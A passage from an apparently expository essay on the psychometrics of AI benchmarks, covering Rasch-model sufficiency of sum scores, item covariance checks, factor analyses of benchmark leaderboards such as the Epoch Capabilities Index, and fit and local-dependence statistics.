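Conversely, if the sum score is sufficient and the answers are locally independent, the items must follow the Rasch model. The proof works by swapping one correct answer for another. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) bases its search for faulty questions on this theorem.

Take two items, j and k, and two patterns of answers that agree on every other item. In the first pattern the model passes j and fails k. In the second it fails j and passes k. Both patterns have the same sum score. Write pⱼ(θ) for the chance that a model of ability θ passes item j. Local independence makes the probability of a whole pattern the product of the probabilities of its single answers, so the other items cancel when one pattern's probability is divided by the other's:

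P(first pattern | θ) / P(second pattern | θ) = [pⱼ(θ) / (1 − pⱼ(θ))] ÷ [pₖ(θ) / (1 − pₖ(θ))]

The right-hand side is the odds of passing j divided by the odds of passing k. If the sum score is sufficient, this ratio can't depend on θ, because otherwise knowing which of the two patterns occurred would give further evidence about ability. The odds of passing j are therefore a fixed multiple of the odds of passing k for models of every ability, so the log-odds of the two items differ by a constant. The same argument applies to every other pair.

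The last step is to choose one item as a reference and use the log-odds of passing it as the ability scale. The log-odds of passing any item j are then θ minus a constant bⱼ, which gives

pⱼ(θ) = σ(θ − bⱼ)

This is the Rasch model, and bⱼ is the item's difficulty relative to the reference item. The argument doesn't assume that ability is a single number. Even if θ were a list of several abilities, the log-odds on the reference item would be one number, and the chance of passing each other item would depend only on that number. So if the sum score is sufficient, the test must be unidimensional.

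Truong and colleagues also offer a separate lemma for unidimensionality, but its proof as written is too restrictive. By a standard result, the sum score is sufficient when the probability of a pattern of answers splits into two factors. One contains θ and depends on the answers only through their sum, and the other may depend on the whole pattern but not on θ. The lemma sets the second factor to 1, which gives all items the same log-odds at every ability, so an olympiad problem would have to be as easy as an arithmetic problem. In the Rasch model, the second factor is exp(−Σ bⱼxⱼ), where xⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it accounts for differences in difficulty. The swap argument allows for these differences, so the theorem doesn't need the lemma.

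*Constant Latent Odds-Ratios Models and the Mantel-Haenszel Null Hypothesis* (Hessen, 2005) shows that, under local independence, the sum score is sufficient if and only if the ratio of odds between any two questions is the same at every ability. Multiple-choice questions with blind guessing don't meet this condition. Suppose two questions have difficulties 0 and 2, a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.25. The odds of passing the easier one are 1.4 times those of passing the harder one for models with ability θ = −2, 3.2 times for θ = 0 and 6.1 times for θ = 2. Weak models guess on both questions, so the two are almost equally hard for them. A guessing floor is compatible with a sufficient sum score only if easier questions have higher floors, which blind guessing doesn't produce.

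In *Sufficient Statistics and Latent Trait Models*, Andersen proved that if there is a most compact summary of the answers that loses no information about ability, and it is the same summary whatever the properties of the questions, then it must be the number of correct answers. Together with the swap argument, this means that an evaluator who chooses a scoring rule before knowing anything about the questions can avoid losing information only if the questions fit the Rasch model.

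### What follows for pairs of questions

The Rasch model has a consequence that evaluators can check in a response matrix: across the population of models, no two items should have a negative covariance. For right-or-wrong answers, the covariance is the share of models that pass both items minus the share expected if the two results were unrelated:

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = P(both correct) − P(j correct) × P(k correct)

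Among models of equal ability, local independence makes this difference zero. Any covariance in a mixed population must come from differences in ability, so

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ))

Now draw two models at random, with abilities θ and θ′, and multiply the differences between their chances on the two items:

[pⱼ(θ) − pⱼ(θ′)] × [pₖ(θ) − pₖ(θ′)]

The more able model has at least as good a chance on both items, so the two differences never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. The average of this product over all such draws is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

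Suppose half the models have ability 0 and half have ability 2, and they take the same two items as before, of difficulty 0 and 2. The stronger half passes the easy item 88% of the time and the hard item 50% of the time, while the weaker half passes them 50% and 12% of the time. Overall, 25% of models pass both items, compared with 21% if results on the two items were unrelated. The correlation between the items is only 0.17, although both fit the Rasch model perfectly. In a sample of 48 such models, it would be negative by chance about one time in ten.

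The proof assumed a single ability, local independence and monotonicity, but not Rasch-shaped curves. Items with unequal discriminations, guessing floors or low ceilings also have non-negative covariances, as long as their curves never fall. A benchmark whose items all correlate positively may therefore be far from the Rasch model, and its sum score may still lose information. A clearly negative covariance is stronger evidence, because it means that at least one of the three assumptions has failed, as when a wrong answer key makes an item's curve slope downwards. If local independence holds, a negative covariance also rules out a sufficient sum score. Truong and colleagues use this to develop statistics that flag individual questions.

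### Questions that deserve different weights

In the 2PL, the odds of passing item j are exp(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)). Multiplying across the items a model passed shows that θ is linked to the answers only through the factor

exp(θ × Σ aⱼxⱼ)

The sufficient statistic is therefore the weighted sum Σ aⱼxⱼ, in which each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. Difficulty doesn't affect the weights, so a correct answer to a hard question counts the same as one to an easy question with the same discrimination.

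Three items, all of difficulty 0 but with discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, show how far the two totals can differ. The last column gives the ability that makes each model's answers most likely.

| | Item with a = 0.5 | Item with a = 1 | Item with a = 2 | Sum score | Weighted score | Most likely ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.19 |
| Model Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.35 |
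| Model R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.19 |

P and Q have the same average, but their estimated abilities are about 1.5 units apart. R answered fewer questions correctly than P but has the higher estimate. Three answers are far too few for a real estimate, but longer tests can also produce such reversals. In *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, Zwitser and Maris (2015) regard such reversals as a problem of accountability. They argue that an institution that judges people by the number of correct answers should reach the same conclusions as it would from the full pattern of answers. Because full sufficiency is so restrictive, they propose a weaker minimum requirement, ordinal sufficiency, which concerns only the order of the test takers.

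Truong and Koyejo take the stricter view that total scores are justified only if the Rasch model holds. Sijtsma and colleagues defend the sum score under much weaker assumptions: a single ability, local independence and monotonicity. They rely on Grayson's 1988 proof that, under these assumptions, test takers with a higher sum score are more able on average and more likely to exceed any given level of ability. The result concerns groups, so it is consistent with the table. Models with two correct answers are more able on average than models with one, even though P ranks below R.

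The two positions differ mainly over what a score should do. Losing information makes a ranking less precise but not meaningless. On a benchmark with thousands of items and one dominant ability, an evaluator who only wants to separate strong models from weak ones may lose very little. Rankings of similar models are less reliable, because the items that separate them may deserve little weight. McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, reports no major disagreement with the content of the defence but questions whether sum scores will improve research practice. Weighted scores are also difficult to use in practice, because analysts must first estimate each item's discrimination.

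### Questions that require different abilities

Grayson's result does not apply when a benchmark mixes abilities. Suppose one item requires only mathematical ability, another requires only coding ability, and the answers are independent once both abilities are fixed. The sign of the items' covariance then depends on how the two abilities vary together across models.

The figures are simple if both abilities follow a joint normal distribution and a model passes an item exactly when it is above average in the relevant ability:

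| Correlation between the abilities | Models that pass both items | Correlation between the items |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 33% | +0.33 |
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 17% | −0.33 |

Someone looking for negative correlations would notice a problem only in the last row. The two items in the first row correlate more strongly than the pair of Rasch items above, partly because their curves are steeper. So neither the sign nor the size of a correlation reliably shows whether two items measure the same ability.

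Truong and colleagues derive a general version for items that draw on several abilities at once. Each item has a list of loadings, λⱼ, which says how strongly success depends on each ability, and the matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the abilities. Then

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) ≈ (a positive number) × λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

For two items that each load on one ability, with variances of 1, the product equals the correlation between the abilities. If all abilities are positively correlated and none of them ever hurts performance, the product can't be negative. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it can give the wrong sign when the product is close to zero, but the sign is always right for jointly normal abilities.

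Mathematical and coding abilities may well be positively correlated, because a developer's newer model is often better than its predecessor at both. A sign check is then likely to pass a benchmark that measures two abilities. If the abilities are negatively correlated, the check may flag a sound coding question because most of the other questions are mathematical.

Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, show that several related checks can miss a second ability. In their ten-item example, five items follow the Rasch model for one ability and five follow it for another, unrelated ability. No pair of items has a negative covariance. Success on each item also rises with the score on the other nine, so plotting success against the rest of the test would not expose the second ability. *Incomplete Tests of Conditional Association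 for the Assessment of Model Assumptions* notes that partial correlations, which adjust each pair for the remaining items, can reveal violations that plain covariances miss. But the partial correlations in the ten-item example are non-negative too.

Ellis and Sijtsma recommend comparing two items among test takers with similar scores on the remaining items. Suppose the ten items are five mathematics and five coding problems, and set one of each aside. Among models with the same total on the other eight, those stronger in mathematics tend to be weaker in coding, since otherwise their totals would be higher. Within such a group, the two problems set aside therefore tend to correlate negatively, but their covariance would be non-negative if all ten problems measured a single ability. This check requires enough test takers in each group, and a matrix with 48 models leaves only a handful.

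### The average as a success rate over tasks

Many evaluators would say that they only want to know what share of a certain kind of task a model completes, and that they never claimed sufficiency. The average over a random sample of such tasks estimates that share. Classical test theory also assumes little about the questions. Sijtsma and colleagues stress that it would allow every item to measure a completely different attribute.

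Suppose a bank draws 500 tasks at random from last year's programming requests, and a model completes 400 of them. The bank can conclude that the model would complete about 80% of last year's requests, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If it gives a second model the same tasks, it can also estimate which model would complete more requests and by how much. Both conclusions hold even if the requests call for twenty unrelated skills.

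This reading weakens one step in Truong and colleagues' argument. They start from the common practice of reporting mean scores and derive their checks by assuming that the mean is sufficient. But people can report a mean without making that assumption. If one of the bank's tasks correlates negatively with the others, it violates an assumption the bank never made, and the 80% may still be right. The bank still has reason to inspect the task, because a faulty grading program could produce the same negative correlation. That fault would distort the success rate by recording failures on work the model had completed.

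A success rate applies only to the mix of tasks used to measure it. Suppose model A solves 90% of mathematics problems and 50% of coding problems, while model B solves 60% and 70%.

| Mixture of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Half mathematics, half coding | 70% | 65% |
| One fifth mathematics, four fifths coding | 58% | 68% |

Each average is correct for its own mixture, but neither shows which model is more capable in general. With a single ability and monotonic items, this reversal could not happen, because the more able model would be at least as likely to answer each item correctly, and its expected average would be at least as high on every mixture. An evaluator who expects a ranking to carry over to other kinds of work is therefore assuming something close to a single ability.

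Even the narrower reading requires a defined population of tasks and a sample that represents it, and many benchmarks have neither. MMLU contains 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, in proportions unlikely to match anyone's work. *Measurement Induced Confounding* adds that test takers who received different sets of questions can be compared only if a person's expected score does not depend on which set they got. Two random samples from the same pool meet this condition on average.

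Grouped tasks also make the average less certain. Truong and Koyejo warn that treating items from different benchmarks as interchangeable can produce estimates that don't generalize beyond those items. The same applies within one benchmark. If the bank's 500 tasks came from 50 randomly chosen software projects, ten from each, and the model's results within a project were correlated at 0.2, the standard error would rise from 1.8 to about 3.0 percentage points.

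Sijtsma and colleagues argue that the value of sum scores ultimately depends on how well they predict practically relevant events and behaviour. The bank can test how well its score predicts by recording what share of next year's requests the model completes and comparing that share with 80%.

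## Do different benchmarks reflect one common ability?

If models differ mainly in one general ability, those that do well on a mathematics benchmark should also tend to do well on coding, science and reading, and broadly they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

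Factor analysis is the usual way to study such correlations. Here its input is each model's overall percentage score on each benchmark.

### From correlations to factors

A correlation matrix lists how strongly each benchmark correlates with every other. This made-up one has two mathematics and two coding benchmarks:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
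| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) puts all benchmarks on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

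In the example, the first component weights all four benchmarks equally. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3, or 75% of the total of 4. The second gives the mathematics and coding benchmarks weights of opposite sign and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15%.

If p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + (p − 1)r. Dividing by p gives the first component's share of the variance, which is close to r when there are many benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81%, and the first component explained 79%. Reporting that "one component explains 79% of the variance" therefore adds little to reporting the average correlation.

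Exploratory factor analysis uses an explicit model of how the scores arise:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + specific part

The factors are latent variables, and a loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. The specific part covers whatever a benchmark shares with no other, including random error. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that PCA has no specific part, so the quirks of single benchmarks end up in its components. With one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. In exploratory analysis, the data determine all the loadings, while in confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which benchmarks belong to which factor.

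The correlations in the table would arise if mathematical and coding ability were separate but correlated at 0.75, and each benchmark had a loading of 0.89 on the ability it measures. Factor analysis can describe these correlations equally well in two ways. One has a general factor with 87.5% of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share) and a small factor that separates mathematics from coding. The other has a mathematics factor and a coding factor of equal size. Analysts switch between the two by rotating the factors, which changes the loadings but not the fit. A dominant general factor and two closely related abilities can therefore describe the same data.

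Analysts must also decide how many factors to keep. In any limited sample, even unrelated benchmarks correlate slightly by chance, so the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is above 1. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst usually keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those of the same rank in the random tables. An older rule, named after Henry Kaiser, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

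Two abilities produced the data in the example, but both rules would keep only one factor because the second eigenvalue is 0.6. When benchmarks correlate strongly, the first factor explains so much of the variance that a real second factor can fall below the level of noise.

### How many factors have researchers found?

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of language benchmarks. As Kearns recounts, they settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, with 33% of the common variance, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values). But 29 models is a very small sample, and the three-factor solution fit the data poorly, reaching 0.70 on a common index of fit where researchers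 usually want at least 0.90.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used far more data. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed redundant ones until 591 remained. The average correlation among twelve tests was 0.73. They first tried to fit abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model with that structure fit acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81 and about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the results justify speaking of the models' achievement rather than their intelligence, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

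*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Zhu also found one factor across twelve benchmarks, but those came from the same company's leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent.

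Another 2026 analysis, by Aviya Maimon and colleagues, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. It used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance explained to decide how many factors to keep. Zhu observes that the number of extra factors depends as much on this choice of rule as on the data. The strong positive correlation between benchmarks is a more stable finding.

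### Model size and release date

In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with both vocabulary and arithmetic, because all three increase with age. Model size and release date could produce correlations between benchmarks in the same way. Larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, even if the skills have little else in common.

Kearns tested whether model size explains the agreement between benchmarks, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. He then fitted a curve to predict each set's scores from the number of parameters, and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the agreement but not most of it.

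Kearns also fitted five factors to the original percentage scores. One accounted for 72% of the common variance, and the number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on it. He concludes that this general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, because it broke up in his preferred statistical model, where the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But that model both included size as a predictor and converted the percentage scores to a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the floor and ceiling. A version with converted scores but without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale, rather than the adjustment for size, broke up the dominant factor.

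Developers of the leading models rarely publish how large those models are, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. His leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 had 421 usable model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but his main results rest on the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After he removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, 89 in all, the drop was 24.1 points.

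Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Scores were available for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs, and only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. Among these 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after he removed a linear trend over time.

A large common factor therefore remains in all three datasets after adjusting for size or date. But none of the adjusted figures measures how much of the agreement is due to a general ability. Larger models may do better because their size makes them more capable, in which case adjusting for size removes part of that ability. Zhu likewise notes that the trend he removes contains real progress. The adjusted scores also still reflect other shared influences. Two models of the same size and age can differ in the quality of their training data or in how much their developers spent on improving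 them after the main training run, and either difference could affect scores on every benchmark.

### When structure and prediction disagree

Zhu also asked whether four of his benchmarks measure something the others don't. He calls these four economic benchmarks because they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. One is Terminal-Bench, in which models work on tasks using a computer's command line.

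His structural test checked whether these four economic benchmarks form a separate factor after the date trend is removed. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so by the rule he had fixed in advance, they do not. When he extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but he treats this result as exploratory because no rule supported keeping three.

In the predictive test, however, three factors did slightly better than a model's average score. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first using the average and then the three factors. To keep the test fair, he estimated the factors again each time, without the hidden benchmark or the models whose scores he was predicting. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The 95% interval for the reduction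 in squared error excluded zero.

The two tests set different thresholds. With 96 rows, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to count, and its actual eigenvalue was 0.91. A second dimension can be far too weak to pass that test and still improve predictions a little, as the mathematics and coding example suggests.

Linear methods, which predicted best overall, did better with three factors than with the average score, but methods based on decision trees did better with the average score. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. The gain is therefore evidence that the whole collection has more than one dimension, but only weak evidence about economic work in particular. Zhu suggests a stronger test, hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, but did not run it.

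### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, as the best models approach full marks. Evaluators then move to harder ones, and old and new models end up with few scores in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect them with a formula that has the same shape as the 2PL but applies to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

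C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply its scores rise with capability. The estimated C is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

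Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. The objection matters more for claims that progress is speeding up than for the ranking of the models.

The index assumes a single capability rather than testing for one. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model and that they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation on average, although it was fitted to those same scores. Its errors also had a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did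 better than predicted on GeoBench.

The choice of benchmarks affects the index, just as the choice of questions affects an average score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

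### A second dimension, and human test takers

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for differences between models that a single capability score misses. It applies PCA to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and all the main benchmarks had positive weights on it. The second was borderline significant under parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they are good at long tasks with tools, such as operating a computer, but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

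The analysis filled each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models. Such estimates can make the data look more regular than they are, so the borderline second component is weak evidence on its own. A later analysis of overlapping data gives it some support. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with separate indices for the two fields. Claude models of most generations did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index would suggest, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

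A single ability scale is much harder to defend when people are included alongside models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual patterns, but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do better on GPQA than on ARC-AGI, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups.

A 2026 extension of the index therefore gives each test taker four abilities, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The test takers include AI models and several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four-ability model predicts held-out scores much better than a version with one ability.

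The evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for these four labels. Only 6% of the table's cells have a score, and repeated fits to the same data produced different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that new releases in a family of models tend to improve. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The fourth ability is also less certain because it depends mainly on old benchmarks that nobody has run on the newest models.

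### Why models improve at everything together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Each new generation therefore improves at all of them.

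In the second world, factor analysis would still find a dominant factor, but it would reflect the money, computing power and effort available to each developer rather than a single ability inside the models. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for this world, because Anthropic's emphasis on coding with tools did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

On a task that no developer had prepared for, a model with a high index should do well in the deep world but might do badly in the contingent world. Epoch AI therefore suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what developers trained their models on.

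The range of existing tests is also narrow. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of his main analysis because including it would have cut the 96 complete rows to 66 at most. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. One of the tests was Raven's matrices, in which the test taker completes a visual pattern, and scores on its picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the same average. Because at most ten models took the picture version, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A general factor from mostly text-based benchmarks may not extend to visual reasoning, which is a reason to run the picture version on many more models.

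### What a narrower pool of models would show

The strength of the first factor also depends on how different the models are. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2019 model will rank below a 2025 model on mathematics, coding and reading, so including both raises every correlation between benchmarks.

A calculation shows the size of this effect. If each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general level and a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific parts are unrelated, then the correlation between two benchmarks is the variance of the general level divided by the total variance.

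| | Models of all ages | Recent frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the general level | 4 | 0.5 |
| Variance of each specific part | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of the first component, 12 benchmarks | 82% | 39% |

The same formula produces the scores in both columns, and only the spread of the models differs. So a weaker first factor among frontier models would not show that general ability had split into separate abilities, and a strong first factor in a mixed pool doesn't show that a single ability exists.

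Krakauer looked for such a change by splitting the models into periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next half-year, and 64% among four released after that. He links the decline to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, but describes the result as provisional. The last figure is almost uninformative, because even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60% on average when scored on only four models. When Krakauer instead kept the earlier models and added new ones one at a time, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

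He also removed the first component from his five core benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets this as specialisation that general ability had masked. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation between benchmarks close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). These figures come from 19 models and need confirming in a larger sample.

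A better study of frontier models would compare models released within a few months of one another. It would use several benchmarks for each proposed ability and run each benchmark more than once, because random error accounts for more of the score differences between similar models. If two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7 with each other but only 0.2 with the coding benchmarks, and the coding benchmarks were also strongly correlated with one another, the models would differ in at least two abilities. If all the correlations were close to 0.3, one general ability plus skills specific to each benchmark would be enough to explain them.

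## Do the questions within a benchmark measure one thing?

Analyses of whole benchmarks use total scores, so they can't show whether the questions within a benchmark measure the same thing. Two benchmarks may have strongly correlated totals even if each contains a group of questions that measures something else. Finding such groups requires the answers to individual questions.

### From a hypothesis to correlations

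In confirmatory factor analysis, an analyst proposes which items depend on which latent variables, estimates the loadings, and compares the correlations implied by the proposal with the observed ones. For right-or-wrong answers, the analyst usually assumes that each answer reflects an underlying continuous quantity, and that an AI model passes when this quantity exceeds the item's threshold. The correlation between two such quantities is called a tetrachoric correlation. If half of the AI models pass each of two items and a third pass both, the ordinary correlation is 0.33 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.50. Analysts prefer the tetrachoric correlation because the ordinary one also depends on the items' difficulty.

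On a leaderboard with several benchmarks, the items could fit together in at least six ways:

| Structure | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others |
| One general factor | All items measure the same ability |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, and these abilities may correlate |
| Second-order | Each benchmark measures its own ability, and a general ability explains why these abilities correlate |
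| Bifactor | Each item depends on a general ability and on an unrelated ability specific to its benchmark |
| Correlated bifactor | As in the bifactor structure, but the specific abilities may correlate with one another |

Each structure restricts the correlations between items differently. Suppose every item on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its own benchmark's factor. The bifactor structure then implies a correlation of 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 between two mathematics items and 0.7² = 0.49 between a mathematics item and a coding item. With independent benchmark factors and no general factor, the second correlation would be zero.

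The second-order structure can produce the same two figures. In this structure, general ability affects an item only through the ability the benchmark measures, so the balance between general and specific influences is the same for every item in a benchmark. In a bifactor structure the balance can vary between items, so a word problem can depend mostly on general ability while an integral depends mostly on ability specific to mathematics.

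### Measuring the fit

A chi-squared statistic, χ², summarises how far the observed correlations are from the implied ones. It grows with the number of AI models, N, so analysts convert it into indices that are easier to compare. The two most common are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

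The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed correlations minus the number of parameters used to explain them. χ²₀ and df₀ are the same quantities as χ² and df, but for a baseline model in which all items are unrelated. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and CFI measures how much of the baseline's misfit the structure removes. By convention, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95 count as a good fit.

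A structure can pass one test and fail the other. With 1,001 AI models, 100 degrees of freedom and χ² = 460, the RMSEA is 0.06. The CFI also depends on how strongly the items correlate. It is 0.95 if χ²₀ − df₀ is 7,200, but 0.80 if weaker correlations reduce that difference to 1,800.

### Links that ability doesn't explain

RMSEA and CFI summarize fit across the whole table and don't locate the misfit. Analysts therefore also check pairs of items, since local independence is an assumption about pairs. The simplest check is the residual correlation, which is the observed correlation minus the one implied by the model. If two items each load 0.8 on a single factor, they should correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If the observed correlation is 0.80, the residual is 0.16, and the items share something besides that factor.

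The psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a version for IRT in 1984, known as Q3. The analyst subtracts each predicted chance of success from the actual answer:

dᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − Pⱼ(θᵢ)

An AI model with a 73% chance of passing an item gets a residual of +0.27 if it passes and −0.73 if it fails. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all AI models. Suppose AI models of equal ability pass each of two items half the time, with 40% passing both and 40% failing both. Every residual is then +0.5 or −0.5, the two items' residuals have the same sign for 80% of the models, and Q3 is 0.6. For independent items Q3 is slightly negative, around −1/(n − 1) on a test of n items, because the ability estimate comes from the same answers. Many analysts therefore flag pairs whose Q3 is at least 0.2 above the average for the test.

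A modification index estimates how much χ² would fall if the analyst allowed one additional link, for example between the unexplained parts of two items. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs, so about 89 pairs would exceed that value by chance, and with thousands of AI models even trivial links become significant. Analysts therefore also estimate the size of the missing link on a correlation scale. The estimate is positive if the two items are more closely linked than the structure predicts and negative if they are less closely linked.

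None of these checks identifies the cause of a link. Besides a shared reading passage or a repeated problem, it may be a demand that has nothing to do with the items' content. Suppose AI models differ in how reliably they follow the required answer format, and call this trait z. If it affects items j and k with strengths cⱼ and cₖ, it adds

cⱼ × cₖ × Var(z)

to their covariance. A chemistry question and a logic puzzle can then have linked answers simply because the grading program rejects badly formatted answers to both.

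### Six structures for one leaderboard

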